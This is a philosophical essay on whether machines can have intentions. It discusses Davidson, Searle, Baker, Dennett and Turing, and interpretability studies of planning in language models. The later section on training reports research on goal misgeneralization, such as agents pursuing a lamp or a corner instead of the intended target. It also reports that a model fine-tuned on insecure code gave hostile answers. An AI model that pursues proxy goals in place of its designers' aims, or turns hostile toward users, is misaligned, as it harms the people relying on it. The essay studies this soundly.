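In "The Material Mind" (1973), Davidson imagined a machine much closer to a person. He supposed that scientists had learned all about the physics of the human body and had built a man named Art from water and other easily available materials. As far as anyone can tell, Art's body and brain work just as a human being's do, and he moves, changes expression and answers questions as a person would. His builders can explain all his movements in physical terms.

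It is hard to find a reason to deny that Art has intentions that would not also apply to the people who built him. He has everything physical that they have, so a sceptic would have to point to something non-physical or to his unusual origin. Davidson later gave more weight to origins, in his example of Swampman, a chance duplicate with no past. If Art can intend to pick up a cup, then a purely physical thing can have intentions even if it was built in a workshop.

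Davidson's main point, however, was that the builders would not have learned any psychology by building Art. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that he wanted to keep materialism while avoiding reductionism, and that he held there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events. He also assumed that mental events cause and are caused by physical ones, and that causes and effects always fall under strict laws. Since no strict law uses mental terms, a mental event that causes a movement can fall under such a law only if it also has a physical description. So Art's intention to pick up the cup is a physical event, although there is no law for identifying which kinds of physical event are intentions to pick up cups.

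This is consistent with supervenience, which Davidson accepted. Supervenience requires a physical difference wherever there is a mental one, but not the same physical difference each time. In the notation used earlier, a function f from physical states to mental ones can exist even if it is an endless list of pairings that no law summarises.

The warehouse example shows why such laws might be hard to find. An engineer notices that a certain memory cell switches on before every trip that A makes by the north aisle. She could take this for an intention to go north, an intention to reach the charger, or a fear of the pallet in the south aisle. To choose, she has to consider what else A believes and wants, and find the interpretation that makes the most sense of everything it does. If she learns next week that A's map had always shown the charger in the south aisle, she may have to revise several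 attributions at once, although nothing about the memory cell has changed. Davidson thought that considerations of overall rationality always constrain which attitudes we attribute, and that physics has no such constraint.

Many functionalists hoped to define intentions by their place among sensory stimulations and bodily movements. They would define an intention to stay dry, for instance, without mentioning that anyone sees rain or opens an umbrella. With a definition of that kind and a complete blueprint, an engineer could calculate what a machine intended. The functionalist Brian Loar presented his account as a refutation of Davidson. Both sides allow that a built thing could have intentions, so for the judge in the warehouse the disagreement is mainly about method. If Davidson is right, she can't work out the robot's intentions from the blueprint and must interpret its behaviour and records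 as a whole. She may still use rough generalisations about memory cells, because Davidson denied only that there are strict ones.

### Searle's Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle agreed that a physical thing can have intentions but denied that running a program could ever be enough. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), he disputed some researchers' claim that a computer running software such as Roger Schank's literally understood the simple stories it answered questions about. If told that a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying for a burnt hamburger, such a program could answer that the man had not eaten the hamburger.

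Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese characters to hand out in response to the ones he receives, and he can identify the characters only by their shapes. People outside call what they hand in "questions" and what they get back "answers", and they cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, which he understands. From outside, his performance in the two languages is equally good, but in Chinese he is doing only what a computer does. The argument is:

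1. A program consists only of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape.
2. Someone could follow any such rules, and give all the right answers, without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. So running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, or for any other state with original intentionality.

Since intentions are about something, A's route planner would not be enough to make A intend to go north.

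According to the *systems reply*, the man in the room is only one part of a larger system that also includes the rules, the paper and the store of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. In response, Searle imagines that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. To the objection that his head now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, Searle replies that they are not remotely alike. With the English one, the man knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, but with the Chinese one he knows only that one squiggle follows another. Searle adds that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, we would have to say that a stomach understands too, since it also processes information at some level of description.

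Searle's rejoinder is weaker than it looks because it relies on a kind of inference that often fails. He infers that the system does not understand because it is part of a man who does not, but a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man's liver may weigh 1.5 kilograms, for example, although the man does not. Searle is right, however, that his opponents need an independent reason to think the system understands. They cannot cite its fluent answers, because the dispute is about whether such answers are adequate evidence of understanding.

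The *robot reply* seems to offer such a reason. If the computer is put in a robot with a camera and limbs that it controls, its symbols will have causal connections to hamburgers, or in A's case to aisles and pallets. Searle noted that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that symbol manipulation is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the characters he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He doesn't see what is in front of the robot, and he doesn't intend to move its arm. In his view, the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

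It is unclear why the man's ignorance should settle this. No single nerve cell in the supervisor's head knows where the trolley is, yet she intends to fetch it. Someone who combines the robot reply with the systems reply can say that the intention belongs to the whole robot, whose camera and motors link its symbols to the aisles, and that the man inside is just a slow component. Searle would answer that once people knew how the robot worked, they would have no more reason to attribute a mind to it than to a mechanical dummy. The two sides have different intuitions about whether intending is like a rainstorm, which, as Searle pointed out, leaves nobody wet when simulated, or like a calculation, which gives a real answer even when simulated.

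Searle thought the program lacked the causal powers of the brain. He compared intentionality to photosynthesis and milk production, which depend on particular chemistry. But when he asked himself whether a machine could think, he replied, "We are precisely such machines." He thought an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think, and that a different chemistry might also work. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) separated the question of whether a machine can think from the question of whether it could think just by implementing a program, and answered no only to the second. He never said exactly which causal powers matter, so a judge has no way to check whether a new kind of hardware has them.

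### Baker's first-person perspective

Lynne Rudder Baker argued that computers lack something that every agent needs. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, set out her argument as follows:

1. An agent must be able to formulate intentions.
2. To formulate intentions, an entity must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

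Baker based the second premise on Castañeda's requirement of a thought like "I shall do A", in which nothing can replace the "I". She illustrated this with a millionaire, J. Johnson, who loses his memory and ends up on a sheep farm. He reads about the missing J. Johnson in the newspaper and believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but he does not believe that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery at about the same time as the newspaper reports that J. Johnson's empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not.

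In Baker's view, nothing like this could happen to a computer. A refrigerator that defrosts *itself* is no different from one that defrosts a refrigerator that happens to be itself, and she thought the same was true of a computer that scans itself. A computer can print "I", but only as another name. Suppose computer Q answers questions about itself and about a second computer, R. Its third-person answers are correct, but whenever a question calls for "I", it answers as if it were R. A person cannot make this mistake. Smith may think she has heartburn when she is having a mild heart attack, but she cannot be mistaken about whose discomfort it is.

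Baker added that no one could program the missing perspective, because a program applies rules to separate items of input, and no rules lead from facts about a person to the realisation "that's me". Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at one, yet he did not realise that he was Laius's killer. She concluded that computers cannot lie, make promises or have wicked intentions.

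Berkich replied that intending requires less. Baker could object that even Davidson's account requires A to believe that by driving north it will charge, and that this belief already contains an "I". Berkich answers that A only has to believe this *of* itself, without thinking of itself *as* itself. This requires that something in A represent A. For example, A's range sensor might detect an obstacle two metres ahead. The reading concerns A's own position, although it contains no name for A and no thought about A.

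Berkich also thought that Baker had too narrow an idea of programming. She seemed to have in mind something like a toy car whose every move is fixed by the notches in a disk. But a robot can collect information that no programmer supplied, learn by trial and error, and even write new programs for itself. Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity their destinations, but the rovers built their own maps and chose their own routes around obstacles. Berkich called this intention "of the crudest sort" and admitted that someone still had to show that a computer can have attitudes such as beliefs.

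Learning and sensors do not directly answer Baker's argument, because a robot that learns may still be applying rules to input. A better objection to her third premise is that some process in the brain leads people to conclude "that's me", even if she is right that no rule specifies when to do so. If that process is physical, it is not obvious why a machine could not go through something similar. Baker's reasoning shows at most that nobody knows how to program such a process.

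Baker later moved somewhat closer to Berkich's position by counting infants and dogs as minimal agents. She credited them with a *rudimentary* first-person perspective and reserved the *robust* kind, which requires a concept of oneself, for persons. She also denied that being made for a purpose makes artefacts inferior to natural objects. These changes leave room for a robot with simple intentions, although Berkich notes that a defender of her original argument could still say that no program supplies even the rudimentary perspective. He also complains that she never explained how children get from the rudimentary perspective to the robust one, as they all seem to do easily.

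### Whether a computation depends on who is reading it

Some philosophers and physicists object that nothing is a computer in its own right:

1. A physical process carries out a computation only because someone interprets its states as symbols.
2. Whether a thing has intentions of its own does not depend on anyone's interpretation.
3. So nothing has intentions of its own just by carrying out a computation.

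Searle had said something similar about the stomach, whose food anyone could treat as input. The physicist Cristi Stoica argued along these lines in 2023, reasoning that convention determines which physical states stand for which symbols. Putnam, who had by then turned against functionalism, had gone further in 1988 and argued that every ordinary physical system carries out every finite program. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because, if they are right, saying that something computes is trivial.

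Suppose that over four seconds A is undecided, set on north, still set on north, and then undecided again because someone has blocked the aisle. In that time the warehouse wall also passes through four states, w₁ to w₄, which differ slightly because its temperature is changing. If we interpret w₁ and w₄ as "undecided" and w₂ and w₃ as "set on north", the wall has gone through the same steps as A. If going through those steps gave A an intention, the wall had one too.

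David Chalmers and others reply that a real computation has to preserve causal structure, including what *would* have happened in other circumstances. Write T for the program's table, which gives the next state for each present state and input. Write F for the physical laws that carry the system from one physical state to the next, and h for the interpretation that assigns a state in the table to each physical state. Then the system carries out the program only if

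h(F(p, i)) = T(h(p), i)

for every physical state p that the interpretation covers and every input i, whether or not they actually occur. If nobody had blocked the aisle, A would have stayed set on north. The wall would have gone into w₄ regardless, and the interpretation counts w₄ as "undecided". So the wall does not carry out A's program.

Chalmers noticed that a rock with a built-in clock and a dial could satisfy a condition like this for some very simple programs. He therefore also required that each part of a computational state correspond to a separate part of the machine. Unlike the wall, A meets this requirement, because it stores its records of its battery, the pallet and its route in different places in its memory, and each can change while the others stay the same.

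This reply deals with the wall, but interpretation still plays some part. Suppose a component in A outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high voltage means 1, the component computes "and". If high voltage means 0, it computes "or", because its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. This need not trouble a functionalist, since the component does the same thing in A however an engineer labels the voltages. Still, it means that the pattern of causes inside A does not by itself settle which function each part computes, and it is even less likely to settle whether a record is about an aisle. To decide that, a judge has to look at how the record is connected to the aisle.

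### Which machines the objections would exclude

Only a few of these objections would exclude every purely physical machine. If Brentano was right that nothing physical is directed at anything, or if Descartes was right that intentions belong to immaterial minds, then neither A nor Art intends anything, and neither would a human body without something non-physical added. A built thing might still have intentions, but it would not be purely physical. Putnam described a traditional view on which God could have joined a soul to a mechanical body as easily as to flesh and blood, and nobody could tell whether Oscar had one.

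Searle's argument and the triviality arguments concern only digital programs. They do not rule out intentions in Art, or in any future robot whose hardware has whatever powers matter in the brain. Baker's original argument has the same limit, although she wrote of machines in general, because her evidence was about what can be achieved by applying rules to separate items of input. Robot A does run a digital program. Searle would not deny it intentions for that reason alone, because he thought that people could also be described as running programs. He would ask whether anything in A besides the program could produce an intention, and he would expect the answer to be no.

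Other objections concern machines without consciousness, whatever they are made of and however they work:

1. Only something capable of consciousness can intend anything.
2. Robot A is not capable of consciousness.
3. So A does not intend anything.

Berkich thinks it would be "daft" at present for robot builders to say that their robots have experiences, so he questions the first premise. A person in dreamless sleep still intends to catch the morning train, which suggests that an intention does not have to be conscious. A defender of the premise could reply that the sleeper can wake up and think about the train, and Searle later held that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Functionalists see no need for this restriction on intentions, and Bratman's account does not include it, so a judge who follows Bratman can credit A with an intention to take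 the north aisle without deciding whether A is conscious. If she accepts the first premise, she will need evidence about whether A experiences anything, which a record of its routes does not provide.

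## Telling what the designer wanted from what the machine intends

Even if the judge accepts that a machine like A could intend to take the north aisle, someone may object that A went north only because "it was designed to". That objection is hard to assess because "design" can mean what the engineers hoped for, what they wrote down, what they built, or what the machine intends at a particular moment.

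What the engineers wanted, what the training objective scored, what the trained controller does, and what robot A intends now can all differ. The engineers wanted boxes to reach the loading bay quickly, without anyone getting hurt. Suppose they trained A on practice runs and scored each run only by the minutes per delivery. A robot that brushed past people's ankles could then score perfectly and still not be what they wanted. The trained controller might also depend on something that wasn't in the scoring formula. If a yellow lamp hung over the bay in the practice warehouse, the engineers may have produced a machine that carries boxes to yellow lamps. Even a complete description of this controller would not be enough to tell what A intends today, since the same controller held a route through the south aisle on Monday and holds one through the north aisle now.

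An engineer can therefore give a machine a place to store intentions without choosing what they will be. In a belief-desire-intention program, the programmer writes the code that keeps a list of commitments, but the list is empty when the program starts. The program adds "north" later, in response to the dispatcher's instruction and the pallet in the south aisle.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

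People doubted that machines could have purposes of their own long before electronic computers existed. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers turned this into the general objection that a machine does only what we tell it to, so any purpose it serves is ours.

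The British mathematician Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) by remarking that machines often took him by surprise. He did not expect this to silence his critics, and he was right, because the answer to a long multiplication can surprise the person who set it, yet nobody concludes that the calculator had a purpose.

Turing's better reply was about machines that learn. He proposed writing a program that imitated a child's mind rather than an adult's, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it. He expected the first child machine to be poor, and thought researchers would have to teach one after another and compare how well they learned. The teacher might know little about what was going on inside the machine.

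A machine's rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, so it seems paradoxical that learning could change them. Turing answered that learning changes only more limited rules, which hold for a time. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, under which Congress can pass and repeal ordinary laws while the rules for making laws stay the same.

Write L for the fixed learning rule, p₀ for the program that the machine starts with, and e₁, e₂ and so on for its experiences. Then

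p₁ = L(p₀, e₁), p₂ = L(p₁, e₂), and so on.

The engineers choose L and p₀, but unless they also choose every experience the machine has, they do not choose p₁₀₀, which may be the program that steers it today. If A spent its first week among forklifts and B spent it in empty aisles, the same L and p₀ might produce one robot that slows down at every corner and another that doesn't.

A defender of Lovelace would have to stretch the word "order" a long way to claim that whoever orders L has ordered everything that results from it. Parents who teach their daughter to read do not choose the books she will read at forty, even if she would never have opened one without their lessons.

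### When the program stops being the programmer's choice

Berkich criticises Baker's idea of programming using the example of a wind-up toy car that came with a set of notched disks, each of which sent it along a different route. Whoever cut the disk chose every turn, so it would be silly to say that the car intended to go left.

Berkich then imagines improvements to the car. With an echo-locator on the front, it could cut its own notches as it met obstacles. Someone would still have chosen how the car responds to a chair leg, but not the route it takes. If the car also had a destination, and recut its notches according to whether it was getting closer, no one would need to have chosen those responses either. Another car might start with an assortment of disks, throw out any that left it stuck, and use the rest as templates for new ones. After enough rounds, it could be following a disk whose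 workings no one understood. In the last version, one disk makes further disks, which may incorporate information the car has gathered about the room.

Berkich thinks that programs that develop in these last two ways have, strictly speaking, no programmer. This goes a little too far, because somebody decided that getting stuck counted as failure, and a different decision would have produced different disks. Still, deciding what counts as failure is very different from deciding that the machine should turn left at the sofa.

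A judge can ask what would have had to change for the machine to act differently. The simple car would have turned right only if somebody had cut a different disk, so its left turn was the disk-maker's choice. The car with the echo-locator would have turned right if somebody had moved a chair. Likewise, if A would have gone south with the pallet in the other aisle, the engineers did not choose the north aisle, although they may well have chosen to make A prefer a clear aisle.

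Even if nobody decided what A should choose, that isn't enough to make the choice A's own. A marble that bounces off a chair leg has no intentions, even though nobody decided where it should go.

### Purposes on loan

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that any aims A has are borrowed from people. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* explains that for Searle the meaning of words is derived intentionality, which rests on the intrinsic intentionality of the mind or brain. Someone who agrees with him can say that the entry for the bay in A's memory, like the word "bay" on a signpost, gets its meaning from people, however cleverly A updates it.

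Dennett's favourite example of derived intentionality was the coin checker in an American drinks machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the device enters a state he called Q and accepts the coin. One might say that Q means "there is a US quarter here". Some worthless metal slugs also put the device into state Q, and we call those cases mistakes. But nothing in the device makes it a detector of quarters rather than a detector of quarters and slugs. We count the slugs as mistakes because the people who built and own the machine want quarters.

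Suppose someone ships the device to Panama without changing anything inside it. Dennett had it on good authority that vending machines could not tell the quarter-balboas minted there between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because the American mints struck them from the same stock. If a Panamanian drinks company picked the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, then the same physical state now means "there is a quarter-balboa here", and a US quarter counts as a kind of slug. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a coin means nothing, at least until someone puts it to use.

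Searle would agree about the coin device. The disagreement is over whether a more complicated machine, or a person, is different. Suppose the warehouse sells A to a hospital with the same floor plan, and the state that used to send boxes to the loading bay now sends linen to the laundry. If A has only its owners' purposes, it acquired a new one when it was sold. Anyone who feels that A is still trying to reach a loading bay credits it with its own aim.

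Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, sharpens this conflict with a story in which John builds a robot, Robby, to mine a medicinal compound, C1, on a distant planet. After the price of C1 collapses, John finds that Robby's C1 detector responds to a valuable solvent, C2, on a second planet, where conditions distort Robby's sensors differently. Robby reports about 4 kilograms of C1 less than a metre down when there are actually 40 pounds of C2 between 50 and 75 feet below the surface.

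John fixes the announcements by putting a three-dollar translation module between Robby's language centre and its voice, and another between its microphones and the language centre. Robby's central system still produces the sentence "I want to extract C1", but everyone hears "I want to extract C2". When Robby's microphones pick up its own voice, the second module turns "C2" back into "C1". John always wanted to make money, and he changed what he wanted Robby to mine without touching the part of Robby that was supposed to hold its desires.

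Which compound Robby intends to mine seems to depend on whether the modules are part of Robby. If they are, its words and behaviour fit an intention to mine C2. If they are devices that John has attached to it, Robby arguably intends to mine C1 and has been tricked. Anderson sees only arbitrary ways to decide what counts as part of Robby. He compares Robby with a neighbour, Sally, who has been kidnapped and taken to an alien planet. She believes she is at home growing flowers, but she is mining C2, and her kidnapper has put two translation devices in her brain. It would be offensive to say that the kidnapper had repaired a defect in her connection with the world.

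Anderson concludes that a thing has intentions of its own only if its interests matter morally, as a dog's do. That would explain why we are so much surer about Sally than about Robby, but a simpler explanation may be that Sally had grown flowers for years and had many beliefs and plans that fit flowers and not mining. A judge who adopted Anderson's view would also need to know whether A can suffer or enjoy anything before she could say what it intended.

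### Dennett's survival robot

Dennett argued that humans, too, get their purposes from elsewhere. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. Your grandchildren will not live long enough to look after it. A fixed installation could not move if somebody decided to build a motorway through it, so you build a giant robot around the capsule. Because you cannot steer while unconscious, the robot has to find its own energy, make its own plans, and decide whether to cooperate with other people's robots. It may take up projects that last a century, and another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you.

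Someone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality has to say that this robot's plans are merely *as if* plans. Dennett then argues:

1. The robot's purposes are derived because somebody built it to preserve something else.
2. As the biologist Richard Dawkins had argued, natural selection built human bodies that preserve genes.
3. So human purposes are derived as well.

Dennett himself raised the objection that genes are too stupid to have purposes and so have none to lend. He replied that natural selection can favour a design for a reason even though nobody has that reason in mind. Hearts, for example, spread because they pump blood, not because their rhythm is appealing. He thought that we must appeal to such reasons to say what any state of an animal is about, and that when they support two interpretations equally well, there is no further fact about which is right.

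This shows how a heart can have a function without a designer, but it does not quite show that our purposes are borrowed from our genes. A signpost has borrowed meaning because walkers read it, but genes do not read our beliefs. When the supervisor believes that it is raining, her belief guides what she does, not what her genes do. So natural selection may have produced creatures whose purposes are fully their own. This gives little support to scepticism about robots, however, because if a process that "built" us to preserve genes could give us purposes of our own, being built to preserve a sleeper does not by itself prevent the robot from having them.

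Who uses A's records therefore matters. The dispatcher can call up A's map on her screen and read it like a signpost. But A also steers by the map, and would keep doing so if the screen broke.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske took a position between Searle's and Dennett's. He told Dennett that we could in principle make an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment of creation. On this view, the survival robot starts with only the functions its engineers assigned to it, however well they anticipated its surroundings. As it learns from those surroundings, its states can acquire functions that do not depend on anybody's plans.

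Dennett had two objections. The first, which he took from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that if a state gets its meaning during a learning period and can be mistaken only afterwards, something has to mark the end of that period. The second is that if learning can give meaning to a state during one animal's life, natural selection should be able to do the same for inborn states over the life of a species. Both are good objections to treating learning as a sharp boundary, but it is still plausible that a robot that has learned its way around depends less on its makers' purposes than one built with a map already installed.

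### What a program cannot supply

Davidson also made history essential in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a posthumous collection. Its essay "Turing's Test", from 1990, discusses Turing's proposal that an interrogator type questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and try to tell which is which. Davidson simplified the test by leaving out the person and asking only whether the machine thinks.

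Suppose a machine taking Turing's test answers in good English and shows a knowledge of the world. This can hardly be an accident, so someone's understanding must be responsible. But it may be the understanding of the programmer, who knew what the words referred to and gave the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The interrogator would then be right to find meaning in the answers, but would be mistaken in thinking that the machine meant anything by them. Davidson objected that the test hides too much outward evidence from the interrogator, who cannot see how the machine's words depend on things that both of them can observe. He did not fault Turing for relying on such evidence.

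Davidson would therefore let us see the machine, but watching it for a few minutes might not be enough. A computer with a camera could print "That's a dog" whenever a dog was in front of it, because its makers knew about dogs. Davidson thought that if the machine had never encountered a dog, we had no reason to suppose it meant anything by the sentence. We can usually assume that a person has the right history, but we have to be told an artefact's history or wait for it to acquire one. Davidson noted that Turing recommended teaching a child machine only as an efficient way to produce a mature one. Davidson himself thought a machine could not have thoughts unless it had learned from dealings with the world.

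In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson said he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips. He was less willing to infer a machine's thoughts from its program, because programmers specify programs entirely in terms of symbols and the operations on them, which doesn't determine what the symbols stand for. An engineer could rename every variable in A's program, changing NORTH_AISLE to X7, for example, without changing how A drives.

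This resembles the argument of Searle's Chinese room, but Davidson drew a weaker conclusion. The gap between symbols and meanings proves only that someone who understands the program may still not know what the machine running it thinks, or whether it thinks at all. It does not prove that the machine means nothing. The engineer meant X7 to represent the north aisle, but to find out whether it does so for A, she has to look at what A does with X7 and how A came to have it.

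Davidson also argued that a machine can't have just one desire. To play chess, someone has to want to win, or at least understand what winning is, and this requires some grasp of rules, games and doing things for their own sake. Real desires also compete with one another and fade after repeated frustration. Beliefs likewise depend on other beliefs. A computer can tell a traveller that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but it doesn't know this if it has no idea what a flight is or where Turin is. Davidson thought that until a system has a great many beliefs and desires, goals and strategies may be represented in it without being its own.

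By this standard, A almost certainly intends nothing, because it has almost no goals beyond delivering boxes and keeping its battery charged. A judge who follows Bratman can use a lower standard, and Davidson allowed that being a thinker is probably a matter of degree, as it is with a growing child. But she should accept Davidson's narrower point that an engineer who calls a certain record A's goal is a good witness to what he wanted the record to be.

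### What training leaves open

Engineers who train a machine have even less control over its goals than those who write its program by hand. Let D be the set of situations in which they train it, and let π be a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation. If r is the reward for an action, the policy's total score in training is

R(π) = the sum of r(s, π(s)) over every situation s in D.

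Suppose one policy carries boxes to the bay and another carries them to yellow lamps. If the only yellow lamp hangs over the bay in every practice run, the two policies take the same actions throughout training and get the same score. Training on this score cannot favour the policy the engineers wanted.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this happens in practice. The CoinRun programs that ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level came from this work and had trained on 100,000 levels. They still avoided obstacles and monsters on the way, so they did not fail through clumsiness. In another game, the researchers rewarded a program for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the program still tended to go to the corner.

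A third game rewarded the program for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so every key was useful. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the program kept collecting keys it could not use. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common, as one would expect if the mistake came from what D left open.

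Training with the same objective and the same data can also produce different results. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of a small added part and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test questions, they all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Some copies had apparently learned to answer yes whenever the two sentences shared the same words, while others had learned to take some account of who did what.

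We need not assume that these models intended anything. But if A and B learned to drive in separate training runs, the two robots could treat an unfamiliar junction differently even if their engineers had the same aim, wrote the same objective and used the same practice routes.

More recent work suggests that such differences don't always appear. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, using nine new seeds for each size. They found that training mostly went much the same way from seed to seed, though a few runs were outliers. The models were small by current standards, with at most 410 million adjustable values. The two results are compatible, because models can be similar on broad measures and still differ on particular cases that their training did little to settle.

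Objectives can also have effects well outside the task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it supplied insecure computer code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same. The result therefore depended on the code's purpose in the examples, and an engineer could not have predicted it from the code alone.

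Training gives us some evidence about a machine's aims. The CoinRun program learned to cross the level, and A probably learned to carry boxes somewhere. Training usually fixes behaviour quite well in situations like those in D, but leaves doubt about behaviour in other situations.

### Putting the two aims in conflict

A judge can investigate this doubt by finding a situation where the designer's aim and the machine's supposed aim require different actions. For example, she might suspect that A takes boxes to the yellow lamp.

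| Position of the lamp | If A is after the loading bay | If A is after the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Over the loading bay | Goes to the bay | Goes to the bay |
| Over the canteen door | Goes to the bay | Goes to the canteen |
| Over both doors | Goes to the bay | Goes to whichever is easier to reach |

A thousand successful deliveries with the lamp over the bay would not help her, because A would make them with either aim. A few runs with the lamp over the canteen might be enough. She should first check that A can still get to the bay and recognise it, or A may go to the canteen only because it is lost. She should also vary the things she thinks irrelevant, because even if A goes to the bay every time, which rules out the lamp, it may be following some other mark of the bay, such as its wide door.

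The result shows what A's behaviour follows now, which may not be what it followed before. Dennett imagined a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in its marshes, which is always methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they call it glug too. Dennett thought there need be no fact about whether the word had meant methane or any gas of that sort, since nothing had ever required the tribe to distinguish them. Similarly, if the lamp and the bay had never been apart, A's earlier trips may have been aimed no more at one than at the other.

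If A delivers the box to the canteen, its engineers will call this a malfunction. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, so it is not a fact about the machine as a physical object. The engineers may be right by their own standard, and A may still have done exactly what it intended to do. But departing from the designer's aim does not prove that A had an intention, since a car with a bent axle also drifts to the left regardless of what its makers wanted. The judge still has to check whether A was committed to reaching the canteen.

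Agreement with the designer is also easy to misread, because a machine that does what its designer wanted may also intend to do it. Suppose A ignores the lamp and takes the box to the bay on every run. The sceptic may say that A was only carrying out the engineers' purpose. But a driver who takes a parcel where her employer wants it to go is also carrying out someone else's purpose, and she still intends to deliver it. The aim began with her employer, who could have chosen a different address, and it became hers when she decided to deliver the parcel there.

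## Evidence for intentions in present language models

Robot A's route planner keeps records that an engineer can open and read. Suppose the warehouse replaces the planner with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model receives the dispatcher's instruction and a description of what the cameras show, and it outputs "I'll take the north aisle, because there's a pallet in the other one." A simpler program turns the sentence into movement. The sentence sounds like someone announcing an intention, but the model learned to write from a huge amount of text in which people announce their intentions, so it might output the same sentence whether or not it had one.

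A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model converts each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation, which combine information from different places in the text. The numbers computed in these layers are called activations. The model then calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pre-training, engineers adjust the model's stored values to make it better at predicting the next token of existing text. In post-training, they adjust these values further so that it answers people as an assistant.

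This procedure allows the model to prepare for something beyond the next token but doesn't require it. Given the accounts of intention described earlier, a good candidate for an intention would be an internal state that represents an outcome, arises before the words or movements that lead to it, helps cause them, and makes the model try another way if the first is blocked. If A's model had such a state, it would settle on north before it output "I'll" and look for another route if a crate blocked the junction.

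### Planning the end of a line

Rhyming verse is a good place to look for such states because a writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word will often get stuck. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and only then choosing a word that rhymed and made sense.

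They built a partial substitute for the model out of 30 million "features" to trace what happened. These are easier to interpret than the model's own components because many of them respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a rhyming sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped to select "like" in the middle of the line, since a comparison can lead to the word "rabbit".

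The researchers then altered these states in the model itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the line end in "green", but only by intervening at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they implanted "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the implanted word 70 per cent of the time.

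So the model had a state that represented a word, was present before the line began, and helped to produce both the word and the phrases leading up to it. It is less clear whether the model changes its approach when one way of reaching its aim is blocked. If its aim was to rhyme with "grab it", suppressing "rabbit" blocked one way of doing so, and it took another. But "habit" was already active as a weaker candidate, and may have become the strongest simply because "rabbit" was suppressed. A better test would force an awkward word into the middle of the line and check whether the model still ended the line with "rabbit".

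Another poem also raises doubt about whether the model aimed to rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", implanting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. A poet set on rhyming would normally reject that word. Perhaps the intervention was too strong for any such check to work, or perhaps the model had no lasting aim to check the word against.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Outsiders could not repeat the work because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights.

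Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, therefore tried a simpler method on 23 models that anyone can download. To steer a couplet from rhymes in "-ing" towards rhymes in "-ight", they calculated

v = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ight" lines − average activations for "-ing" lines),

taking the activations from the end of the first line, and added v there, at a single token. One model's second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Across the models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines ended in the right one. The method also worked on answers to questions, where changing the planned noun could change an earlier "a" to "an".

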